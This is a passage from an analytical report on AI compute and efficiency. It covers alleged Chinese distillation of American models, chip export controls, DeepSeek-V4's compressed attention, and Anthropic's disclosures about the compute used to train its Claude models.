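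The most detailed government accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they also objected to DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs because it excludes the cost of distilled data. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but they did not say it had directed them.

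Anthropic gave new counts the same month in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
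| Z.AI | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no new count | – |

DeepSeek's count covers only two weeks. If Alibaba's campaign ran for all three months, DeepSeek's daily rate was about half of Alibaba's.

These totals are a poor measure of how much training data the companies obtained. Most of Z.AI's exchanges went to cleaning up text it had already collected. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers. This would also have reduced the load on their own chips, though Anthropic doesn't suggest that as a motive. Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into training data for three generations of its Qwen models, but also used Claude to help with research on model design.

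Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls. Some independent evidence supports the claims. Researchers have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and the results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI mentions this work but is unsure how much weight to give it, partly because there have been similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

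### China's denials and the companies' own engineering

Chinese officials reject the accusations. The embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", and its spokesman Liu Chang called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the charges "groundless" and credited "scientific and technological self-reliance". None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web.

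Osmonbekov also interviewed Brendan Burke, a chip analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, who credits the companies' own engineering. Burke says Chinese laboratories cut the compute needed for the attention mechanism about tenfold, and that they looked for a more efficient method because they had less compute. American laboratories, he says, at first just added compute to an inefficient technique.

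This argument repeats the scarcity hypothesis, and its example is a good one because distillation cannot easily explain it. A model's answers can be used to train a student model to approach a problem, but they don't contain the design of the model that produced them. A laboratory has to invent a form of attention that needs less compute or find it in published research, and the same is true of V3's mixture-of-experts design and communication code. Burke's comparison with American laboratories is harder to assess because they keep most of their recent designs secret.

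### How much of the efficiency was borrowed

Suppose a Chinese laboratory matches a year-old American model with a tenth of the training compute. If distillation supplied a factor of three to five, in line with Epoch AI's "several-fold", the laboratory's other methods supplied only

10 / 5 = 2 to 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3

That is about a year of ordinary progress at Barnett's threefold rate. Even a factor of 1.5 from distillation would reduce the rest of the gain to 6.7. This is above Barnett's rate but close to ordinary progress by the sixfold estimate of Ho and colleagues, who left out models they knew to be distilled.

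Distillation probably contributed little to V3 itself. The agencies date DeepSeek's organised campaigns from late 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 that December, so data from those campaigns could have affected only the last stages of its training. Earlier extraction, of the kind Microsoft's researchers described, could have contributed more. But most of V3's advantage over Llama came from its mixture-of-experts design, which doesn't depend on another model's outputs.

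Later models may have used much more of their rivals' output. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Anthropic's February totals amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all from MiniMax and Moonshot. He thought this was enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens, but he called DeepSeek's share negligible. By July, DeepSeek's two-week total was 80 times its February figure, or 120 to 300 billion tokens by the same conversion. His judgement about DeepSeek therefore no longer holds for models it trained after that, unless most of the traffic served customers.

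The timing casts doubt on the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot released K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Lambert's *How distillation is used today* concludes that Fable probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher. But Fable 5 is only one of 18 American models that the agencies say Moonshot distilled for K2 and K3, and Moonshot could well have learned from the older ones.

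Several writers argue that distillation now matters much less than the agencies claim. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes the case in three steps:

1. Developers use a teacher's answers mainly to get a model started. The large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
2. At that later stage the model has to learn from its own attempts. Another model's answers are a poor substitute, because they don't reflect what the student itself would do.
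3. A laboratory can get started without a teacher. DeepSeek showed this with R1-Zero, and a developer can also sample many answers from its own model and keep the correct ones.

The essay adds that American companies also buy worked answers, paying human experts billions of dollars to write them. Chinese companies could hire Chinese experts, but copying a model is cheaper and easier. Zyphra itself trains on other models' outputs, so the essay comes from a company with experience of the method and a reason to defend it.

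Lambert agrees about the trend. He describes fine-tuning, typically on about a million prompts, as the start of a long process in which reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the final result. He finds distillation most useful when a laboratory enters a subject where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open projects have had trouble replacing their older teacher models with newer ones, and sometimes a smaller model works better.

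These arguments suggest that calling distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy is an exaggeration, but they don't show that it saves little. Without a teacher model, a developer has to pay experts or generate many more failed attempts. The Zyphra essay concedes that the second option is somewhat inefficient in compute, which Chinese laboratories are short of. The agencies also count more than worked answers as distillation. Z.AI, for example, had Claude grade its models' outputs, filter its training data and write new tasks, according to Anthropic. Lambert doubts that grading by a stronger model adds much, because the grades are noisy and the best models cost too much to use that way. The new tasks may be more useful, since he says good prompts are often the hardest thing to get.

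A chip shortage could still have led Chinese laboratories to distill rivals' models. Interconnects describes paid access to a model as one of the few ways for a laboratory to get more compute when it has money but cannot buy enough chips. Lambert expects that Chinese laboratories have become especially good at distillation for this reason. If so, the chip controls did change their methods, but the new methods rely on a rival's discoveries, so the gains do not count as the developer's own. Laboratories also have a reason to distill without a chip shortage, because distillation is cheaper for anyone who is behind. Lambert's own team used it for Olmo 3.

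Anthropic took the argument further in February, writing that people mistake progress made through distillation for proof that export controls have failed, and that distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips. The first point is fair, but the second is doubtful for the fine-tuning stage. Training on 100 billion tokens, as in the earlier example, would take about 18,000 chip-hours at the rate V3's chips worked, or a day and a half on the 512 chips that DeepSeek used for R1. Chips matter far more for the reinforcement learning that follows, where the student model has to generate its own answers.

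### Tighter defences and the delay to GLM-5.5

In 2026 Anthropic made its models harder to distil. It improved its tools for detecting distillation when it launched Fable 5, began to show summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning, and required some users it found suspicious to verify their identity. These measures are a rough natural experiment, because losing access should have slowed the Chinese companies down if they depended on distilling American models.

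Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but had not done so when Reuters reported on the delay on 26 November. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to the Reuters story carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too. Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

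This has serious flaws as an experiment. The claim about GLM-5.5 comes from one anonymous person, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.AI's previous release, and developers often miss deadlines when they scale up that much. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, which makes the cause of any later delays hard to identify. Moonshot also never ran out of models to distil from, since it could switch to other companies' models.

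The reported delays are also short. Before the new limits on computing, Z.AI still hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, so distillation safeguards explain at most part of a delay of a month or two. Those limits could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Based on these companies' expectations, losing chips would hurt them more than restrictions on distillation have so far.

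Z.AI also released a stopgap, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The company says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, Z.AI would have made the gain itself while American models were getting harder to access for distillation, although data collected earlier could still have helped.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that permanently losing distillation would be a "temporary setback" that hurts independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. The evidence so far fits this prediction better than Kratsios's suggestion, reported by Axios, that distilled models' abilities may not last as detection improves. But a few weeks of delay at two independent companies is too little evidence to settle the matter. A better test would follow the same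 companies through 2027 and compare them with Chinese laboratories that relied less on American models. It would also need to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the computing limits.

### Oversight at the point of access

Like R1's small distilled models, a student model of V3's size would stay below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a law based on training compute would not cover it unless the law also named distilled models. Distillation may also spread risks along with skills. In Anthropic's own experiments, the teacher's safeguards did not carry over to the student, but distillation helped models acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers contained little on those subjects.

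But a student model needs a teacher, and using the best closed models as teachers means sending requests to the companies that run them. Each new generation of teachers requires fresh access. The companies can look for patterns in the requests, check who their customers are and cut some of them off. Governments can therefore regulate this access even when the student's training run is too small to notice. A company can also withhold a model from general sale. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public cannot use.

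The least careful provider limits how well this kind of oversight works, because companies can switch to it. Anthropic says Z.AI gave up on Fable's cyber abilities and turned to two models whose safeguards it judged weaker, an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta follows the same pattern. Companies can also get access indirectly, as SenseTime, another Chinese company, did by buying collections of other people's conversations with Claude.

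The September advisory therefore recommends that American developers share information, detect distillation and change how their models respond to it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. Changing the responses could mean subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop completely while companies sell access to their models, and he expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect.

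Open models have no such point of access. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and train on its answers without Moonshot seeing any requests, and nobody can recall the weights. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used data from K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. If Moonshot did learn from Claude and GPT, some of what it learned may have come back to an American developer legally through K2.5.

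## Chinese laboratories under tighter chip limits in 2026

In 2026 the United States had seven or eight times as much AI compute as China, yet most estimates put the best Chinese models less than a year behind. Many observers conclude that Chinese laboratories get far more out of each chip. Distillation and the ordinary improvement of methods everywhere explain some of the mismatch. How much of the rest scarcity could explain depends mainly on how far behind the Chinese models really are.

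### Chinese and American compute

Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View estimate that the United States had three times as much deployed AI compute as China in 2023 and almost eight times as much by early 2026. Huxiu published their article in Chinese as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026). Dan Wang puts the ratio at about seven in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026).

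The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from spending instead. Chinese companies reportedly spent about four times less on AI chips than American ones in 2025, and the group tentatively estimates that sanctions make their compute 60 percent more expensive. Together these imply that American companies bought

4 × 1.6 = 6.4

times as much compute that year. Lower spending accounts for about three-quarters of this gap on a logarithmic scale. However, some of the low spending may itself be due to export controls, since a company can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell it. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that both the controls and limited capital constrain Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. Azhar and Petrovic report that Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion in the United States.

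China's own chip production is much further behind. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. Azhar and Petrovic put Huawei's planned output of 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips at about a tenth of Nvidia's shipments, but that compares numbers of chips and not their computing power. Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Adjusted for that difference, 750,000 Huawei chips equal 94,000 to 150,000 Nvidia chips, which is within the range Feith cited.

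Huawei's data centres are also smaller. Cottier estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Chinese laboratories have therefore depended heavily on American chips, including chips they rent abroad.

### How far Chinese models lag

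Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index and uses it to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its latest model series, DeepSeek estimated the lag by comparing scores on reasoning tests. Azhar and Petrovic also cite an estimate from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a longer range for the lag, as Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.

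| Estimate by | Date | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | Index of many benchmarks | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek | first half of 2026 | Reasoning tests | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | by May 2026 | Benchmark performance | 8 |
| Liang | July 2026 | Personal judgement | 6 to 18 |
| Wang | November 2026 | Personal judgement | 6 to 9 |

DeepSeek's low figure covers only reasoning, with the model set to think for as long as possible. The company says the model also trails Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge tests.

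Benchmark comparisons can include only models that outsiders can use, and Chinese developers release many of their best ones. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.AI, says in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap "may in fact be widening", because American companies keep many of their models private.

### The claim that China gets 4 to 7 times more from each unit

A widely repeated claim holds that China has an eighth of America's compute, is six to eight months behind, and gets 4 to 7 times as much from each unit. It comes from Azhar and Petrovic's article, which they wrote after a week of visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations. They reason as follows:

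1. At the end of 2025, China had about as much AI compute as the United States had two years earlier.
2. If half of it served users, Chinese laboratories had about as much compute for training as American ones had in mid-2023.
3. A scaling law that treats efficiency as constant would then put Chinese models at least two years behind.
4. The measured lag is much shorter, so Chinese laboratories must be more efficient.

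The multiple is therefore a residual: it includes everything that shortens the lag apart from the amount of compute. A simple formula gives similar numbers:

M = R / g^L

R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, g is the yearly growth factor of American compute, and L is the lag in years. Dividing R by g^L gives M, the ratio of American compute when American models were as good as Chinese ones are now to current Chinese compute. If China has as much compute as the United States had two years ago, and the United States now has eight times as much, then R is 8 and g is √8, or about 2.8. An eight-month lag gives M = 8 / 2.8^(8/12) = 4, and a six-month lag gives 4.8. Using only training compute, in which China was two and a half years behind, raises R to about 13.5 and M to between 6.7 and 8.

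The biggest problem is the assumption of constant efficiency. At Barnett's rate of threefold a year, a laboratory that matches an eight-month-old model should need 3^(8/12), or 2.1 times, less compute than the original developer did. The table removes this ordinary progress from M, using total compute (R = 8):

| Lag | M | M after removing ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8 | 2.7 |
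| 8 months | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 18 months | 1.7 | 0.3 |

With a lag of eight months, Chinese laboratories look about twice as efficient as the trend predicts. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, their advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.2. With a lag of a year or more (within Liang's range), they have no advantage. If Tang is right about unreleased American models, the true lag could easily be that long.

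Distillation could account for the rest. The share of compute that goes to inference is also uncertain. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese services processed about 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, or 300 trillion a day. Their Chinese translators note that the official figure for March was just over 140 trillion a day. If inference takes less compute than Azhar and Petrovic assume, more is left for training and the multiple is too high.

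The national compute ratio may instead understate a Chinese laboratory's efficiency. Five large laboratories dominate American training compute, while many Chinese companies share a smaller pool, so a single Chinese laboratory may have much less than an eighth of an American rival's compute. The best check would be to compare the training compute of individual models, but leading American companies rarely publish it.

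### Compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4

The engineering provides more direct evidence. V4 comes in two sizes, both mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can handle a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. At that length, most of the computation goes into attention, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

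V3 already shortened the list of numbers that the model stores for each token. V4 also merges the lists of neighbouring tokens. About half of its layers use compressed sparse attention, which works in four steps:

1. The model combines the stored numbers for each small block of tokens into a single entry, using weights it learned in training.
2. A small component called the indexer scores how relevant each entry is to the new token.
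3. The model keeps only the entries with the highest scores.
4. It computes attention over those entries, plus an uncompressed copy of the most recent tokens.

The indexer calculates several simple relevance scores and adds them up:

score of entry s = sum over h of w_h × max(0, q_h · K_s)

Here K_s is a short summary of the block, q_h is one of several short descriptions of the information relevant to the new token, and w_h is the weight on that description. The indexer still scans every entry, but this takes far less computation than full attention.

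Most of the other layers use heavily compressed attention, which merges much larger blocks and then reads all of them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 layers compress the text 128 to 1. For a million-token document, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 entries instead of a million.

DeepSeek also stores most of these numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory they need by nearly half. The indexer calculates in 4 bits. DeepSeek stores the weights of most experts in 4 bits too, but says this doesn't yet speed up the arithmetic, because current chips multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

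*DeepSeek-V4* compares both models with V3.2, an updated version of V3, on a million-token text:

| Model | Operations per new token | Memory for stored keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 100% | 100% |
| V4-Pro | 27% | 10% |
| V4-Flash | 10% | 7% |

These are DeepSeek's estimates for the most favourable case, and the savings are smaller on short texts. DeepSeek also converts operations to 8-bit equivalents, so part of the fall in the middle column may come from lower precision.

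In September, V4.1-Flash reduced the memory further. According to *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), a post on the personal blog insufferable.dev, the model revises the compressed attention, lets layers reuse one another's stored entries and keeps those entries in 4 bits. The post puts the memory needed for a million tokens at 48.07 gigabytes for V3.2, 3.51 for V4-Flash and 0.89 for V4.1-Flash. A server with 80 gigabytes free for this purpose could hold one conversation of that length with V3.2, 22 with V4-Flash and 89 with V4.1-Flash.

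### Savings in training

V4's savings in training are harder to measure. The usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token gives:

V4-Pro: 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro took about three times as much compute to train as V3, so DeepSeek did not use its better methods to reduce its flagship's training compute. V4-Flash took about a quarter less than V3, yet before post-training it beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek achieved this by training a smaller model on more than twice as much text as it had used for V3. The comparison shows progress, but it doesn't show how much compute the old design would have needed to match V4-Flash, so it can't establish whether V4-Flash improved efficiency faster than the trend.

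One source of the improvement is Muon, a method for updating the weights during training. DeepSeek adopted it from researchers elsewhere, who introduced it in 2024. An ordinary update may change a table of weights strongly in a few directions and barely at all in others. Muon evens out these changes, and DeepSeek says the model then learns faster and more stably. V4 also widens the pathway that carries information between layers. DeepSeek limits how much each layer can amplify the signal on this pathway, because training often became unstable without this limit.

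DeepSeek also improved how it hides communication delays. V4 divides the experts into small groups, so that a chip can calculate with one group while receiving the data for the next. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong alternatives, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. The method works on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. V4 also drops V3's four-server limit, which DeepSeek had presented as a way to cope with the H800.

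Z.AI claims that its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times. Even if so, the compute saving may be much less than three- or fourfold, because compute depends more on the number of parameters used per token than on the total. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but uses only 1.3 times as many per token. The memory saving is more certain. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.4 would fit on ten 80-gigabyte chips, while a 3-trillion-parameter model would need 38.

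| Method | Saves training compute? | Saves inference compute? | Saves memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compressed and sparse attention | Somewhat, on long texts | Yes, mostly on long texts | Yes |
| 8-bit and 4-bit storage | No | Little on current chips | Yes |
| Muon | Yes | No | No |
| Hiding communication delays | Saves time, not operations | Saves time, not operations | No |
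| GLM-5.4's design | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if the claim holds |

Inference savings can also make reinforcement learning cheaper, because the model generates so many answers during training.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule restricting Chinese companies' rental of advanced American chips abroad. Since 19 November, data centres outside China have needed a licence to give companies headquartered in China access to large amounts of computing on these chips. The rule came during a scandal at Nvidia. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that $10 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

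If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing and has to move from six-monthly to yearly releases, as it expects, its newest model will be six months old on average instead of three. Its users would fall another three months behind the American frontier on average, even if each new model were as close to that frontier at release as before. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects a lag of up to nine months.

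DeepSeek put new limits on free use of its chatbot to save computing power. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes daily caps, a maximum input length and an end to very long conversations. Reports of these limits appeared in November, but the timing doesn't show that the chip rule caused them. Still, the limits show that a company can greatly reduce the computing power needed to process long texts and not have enough chips to meet demand.

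Data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent from its level at the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The lower price is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, though rental prices also fall for other reasons.

### Evidence for a spur and for a brake

V4 and V4.1 are good evidence that a laboratory under export controls can make inference much more efficient. This suits a company short of chips, which gains most from serving more people with each one. Osmonbekov quotes Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a firm that measures companies' use of AI, who finds that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models are still better at the hardest tasks. Prices aren't a direct measure of efficiency, because they also depend on profit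 margins.

But DeepSeek explains V4's design without mentioning chip shortages. It says the computation required for attention was limiting long reasoning and long tasks, which is a problem for every laboratory. Azhar and Petrovic think the controls created stronger competitors, but they also credit fierce competition among Chinese laboratories and their practice of publishing methods, which spreads good ideas quickly. Other Chinese laboratories adopted DeepSeek's latent attention within about a year. This openness would speed up progress even if everyone had enough chips.

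The developers mostly say the shortage slows them down. Azhar and Petrovic heard in every meeting that the laboratory did not have enough compute, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models. Liang attributes the lag mainly to a lack of compute rather than of talent. They have an interest in getting the controls lifted, but their complaint is plausible because methods that save memory during inference do little to make up for experiments that were never run.

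RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares a laboratory short of chips to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make one excellent product but can't make many products or supply a large market. The analogy fits DeepSeek, which had enough chips to train V4-Pro but not enough to let everyone use its chatbot freely. The evidence so far best supports a modest version of the scarcity hypothesis, in which a shortage pushes laboratories toward more efficient inference but leaves them with weaker models than they would otherwise have.

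### What releases in 2027 would show

The new rule makes a rough test possible. Suppose China's compute stays the same for a year while America's grows another 2.8-fold, and that methods everywhere improve threefold. American effective compute then grows 2.8 × 3 = 8.5 times, and Chinese effective compute only three times. The extra lag is the time the American frontier takes to grow 2.8-fold:

ln 2.8 / ln 8.5 ≈ 0.48 years, or about six months

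If the lag starts at Epoch AI's average of seven months, Chinese models would be about 13 months behind by late 2027. To keep the lag at seven months, Chinese laboratories would have to improve their methods 8.5-fold in a year instead of threefold.

If scarcity strongly drives efficiency gains, Chinese laboratories' lag should stay near seven months even as the compute gap widens. Their new models should need much less training compute than the trend predicts, and the savings should come from methods that other laboratories don't yet have. If scarcity mainly slows progress, the lag should grow towards a year or more and major releases should become rarer. Developers would probably find ways to run models with less memory in either case, so another fall in memory use would not show which effect is stronger.

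The effect of the tighter limits will be hard to measure if the supply of chips changes again. In Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), experts say the restrictions give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip production. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group considers a future in which Washington bargains with China over the controls and one in which it enforces them strictly, and thinks a middle course is more likely. Tighter defences against distillation would also slow Chinese laboratories, regardless of their chip supply. The most useful comparison would be between laboratories that relied on rented chips abroad and those with enough of their own in China. Researchers would need the number of active parameters and the amount of training text for each model, both of which DeepSeek published for V4.

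## American laboratories: efficiency gains without export controls

American laboratories can buy as many advanced chips as they can pay for. If they have reduced the compute needed for a given capability about as fast as Chinese laboratories have, gains of that size did not require export controls. This comparison used to rest on guesses because the leading American companies kept their training compute secret. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed a rough figure for its Claude models' training compute, which was well below what outsiders had assumed.

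### Anthropic's training compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the same figure the same day and clarified that it includes reinforcement learning.

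In that thread Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of models from their prices and the hardware that runs them, revised an earlier guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training text per parameter. The new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. By the usual formula, these come to:

Old guess: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

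New guess: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The revision makes Chinese training look less efficient by comparison. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training. An Opus 4 model took 31 times as much under the old guess, but only 7.5 times as much under the new one. If the Opus model is also more capable, the difference in efficiency is smaller still. Some of DeepSeek's apparent advantage may therefore have come from outsiders overestimating the compute used in American training runs.

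Nesov points out that the word "most" in Anthropic's disclosure leaves room for its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He also suspects that Anthropic may have partly distilled one of the later Opus 4 models from Mythos, in which case that model's total leaves out some of the compute behind it. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 notes in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Anthropic has not published how much each new method contributed. Outsiders therefore can't separate the gains from better model design, better data and more reinforcement learning.

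McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but has no access to their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But Mertens and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI had similar efficiency factors in models released up to March 2025. They relied on outside estimates of compute for closed models, and if those were too high for Claude, Anthropic would have looked less efficient than it was.

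### How fast Anthropic has improved

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If so, better methods or data must account for much of the acceleration.

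The estimate is imprecise. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI systems helping with the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers produce more ideas to test, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute at the same time, and the extra experiments account for part of the acceleration. Tadepalli infers this expansion from the incentive and does not measure it. But if the argument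 is right, plentiful research compute helped speed up Anthropic's efficiency gains, as the rival prediction would suggest.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan wrote his article in reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In November Pachocki had published OpenAI's pre-training loss since GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories use loss, among other measures, to set common limits on their progress. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Each company measures it on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two companies' curves but not their values.

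Kaplan set these losses against scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
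| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, the fall of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 would be worth

10 × 0.002 / 0.028 ≈ 0.7 points

but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Nearly all of its gain must have come from what OpenAI did after pre-training.

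This helps explain why, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had learned that a model with a worse loss could beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points. No export rule prevented the company from doing another, larger pre-training run.

A gain at constant loss comes only partly from algorithmic efficiency, because reinforcement learning takes compute too, and loss doesn't measure it. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 also use more inference compute for each answer, so part of their 22-point range reflects compute that moved from training to inference. The table shows that American companies found a more effective way to use their compute, but it doesn't show how much they saved in total.

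Open models show a similar pattern. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov does not know whether the result holds for closed models.

Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he also objects that a company could shift the number by changing its training mix or the test format, and that a cap would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would instead combine a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Loss does fall when pre-training methods improve,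 however, so it reflects improvements that a FLOP count does not. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers loss to compute for this reason.

### Where the money goes

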